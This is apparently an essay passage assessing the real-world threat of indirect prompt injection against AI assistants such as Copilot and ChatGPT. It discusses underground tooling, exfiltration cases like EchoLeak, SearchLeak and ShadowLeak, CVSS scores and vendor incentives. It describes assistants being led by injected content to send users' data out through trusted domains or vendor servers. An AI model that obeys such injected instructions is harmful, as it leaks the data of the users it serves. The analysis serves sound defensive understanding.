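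Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that members of closed criminal forums are discussing indirect prompt injection, and developing and advertising tools for it. Some of the tools are available by subscription, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026). The advertisements show criminal interest, but they don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has bought them. Proofpoint, which sells email security, expects injections in calendar invitations and malicious advertisements in the coming months.

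### Easier ways to steal data

Criminals may have little need for prompt injection. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* attributes 35 percent of cloud incidents in 2025 to abuse of valid accounts. A criminal with a user's password can read that user's whole mailbox without having to fool a model. Incidents with fake CAPTCHAs, which imitate the "prove you are human" test to trick people into installing malware, rose by 563 percent in a year.

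In 2025, a criminal group persuaded an employee of a US law firm to grant remote access to a workstation. Within four minutes the group was trying to send files out. A firewall blocked the first attempt, so the group switched to Google Drive, and CrowdStrike detected the theft before it was complete. EchoLeak took much more work because Aim Labs had to get past several defences in turn. Microsoft could have broken the attack at any time by changing one of them.

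Google expects more attacks because assistants have become more valuable targets and criminals can use AI agents to automate the work. Cato's researchers similarly used agents to find the ReLeak flaws.

### Why the absence of reports may mean little

In the law firm's case, the firewall and the monitoring service could act because the files were leaving from the victim's own workstation. In ShadowLeak, by contrast, the data left from OpenAI's servers, where no customer's firewall could detect it. In SearchLeak, both the link and the traffic from the victim's browser involved genuine Microsoft domains, which security tools were less likely to flag (Underhill, 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*).

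A company that noticed a theft might also mistake its cause. If an attacker used SearchLeak to steal a login code and then signed in to the victim's account, investigators would find a valid login and could easily record the incident as account abuse. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

How much the silence proves depends on how many thefts one has in mind. Suppose each theft has a 10 percent chance of being discovered and made public. If the chances are independent, the probability that n thefts all stay hidden is

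0.9ⁿ.

The chance that no theft would be reported is 59 percent for five thefts and about 0.5 percent for 50. The second figure is too low, because thefts through the same unmonitored channel would tend to stay hidden together. Even so, the absence of reports is reasonable evidence against widespread theft, but weak evidence against a few careful attacks on chosen companies. A spy agency would be more likely than a criminal gang to carry out such attacks, and it wouldn't announce them with a ransom demand.

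### What a severity score measures

News reports often quote EchoLeak's score of 9.3 out of 10 as a sign of how much danger people were in. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage a successful attack would do. In the simplest case, the calculation is

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place.

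NIST gave EchoLeak a severity score of 7.5, the sum of 3.89 for exploitability and 3.60 for impact, rounded up. The exploitability score reflects an easy attack over the internet that needs no account and no action from the victim. The impact score reflects a high loss of confidentiality without tampering or disruption. Microsoft's score was higher because it also counted tampering and spread to other components.

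SearchLeak's two reported CVSS scores differ because requiring the victim to click a link lowers exploitability to 2.84 and the score to 6.5. A score of 6.5 is "medium" on the CVSS scale, but Varonis called the flaw critical, according to Expert Insights.

EchoLeak's CVSS score of 9.3 does not depend on whether, or how often, attackers used it. CVSS allows an adjustment for known exploitation, but the scores in headlines usually leave it out. CVSS also rates an attack's complexity only as low or high, which is too coarse to reflect how often an injection works.

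### Companies that report flaws and sell protection

Aim, Varonis, Cato and Radware all sell security products, as do the companies behind most of the surveys, so they have an interest in making the threat look serious. Unit 42 lists Palo Alto Networks' products before and after its findings. AI vendors have the opposite interest. Google, which makes Gemini, ends its survey with assurances about its own defences. Khodayari and colleagues work mostly at universities and research institutes. Their survey is useful partly because they have less to sell, and like Google's, it found that attempts at data theft are rare.

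The commercial interest shows most in claims about how much an attacker could take. A Varonis research director told Underhill that the reach of its Copilot attacks "effectively spans everything the user can access", while Varonis' demonstration of SearchLeak took the title of an email. The larger claim is probably right, but it is an inference. In the main cases, vendors confirmed that there was a flaw and left many of the details to the company that found it:

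| Flaw | What the vendor confirmed | What depends on the finder's account |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The flaw, its score and the fix | The steps of the attack |
| SearchLeak | That an attacker could obtain data over a network, and the fix | The role of Bing and the range of data at risk |
| ShadowLeak | That it had resolved the report | The 100 percent success rate |
| Slack AI | That an attacker could phish for "certain data", and the patch | That anything in a private channel was at risk |
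| PromptArmor's attack on Rovo | That it had received the report | That the attack worked with web search turned off |

A vendor's fix is fairly strong evidence that an attack worked, since vendors have little reason to spend months repairing a flaw that doesn't exist. A refusal to fix a reported flaw is weaker evidence that the attack doesn't work. For example, OpenAI at first declined to fix ChatGPT's image flaw, which Rehberger later demonstrated live.
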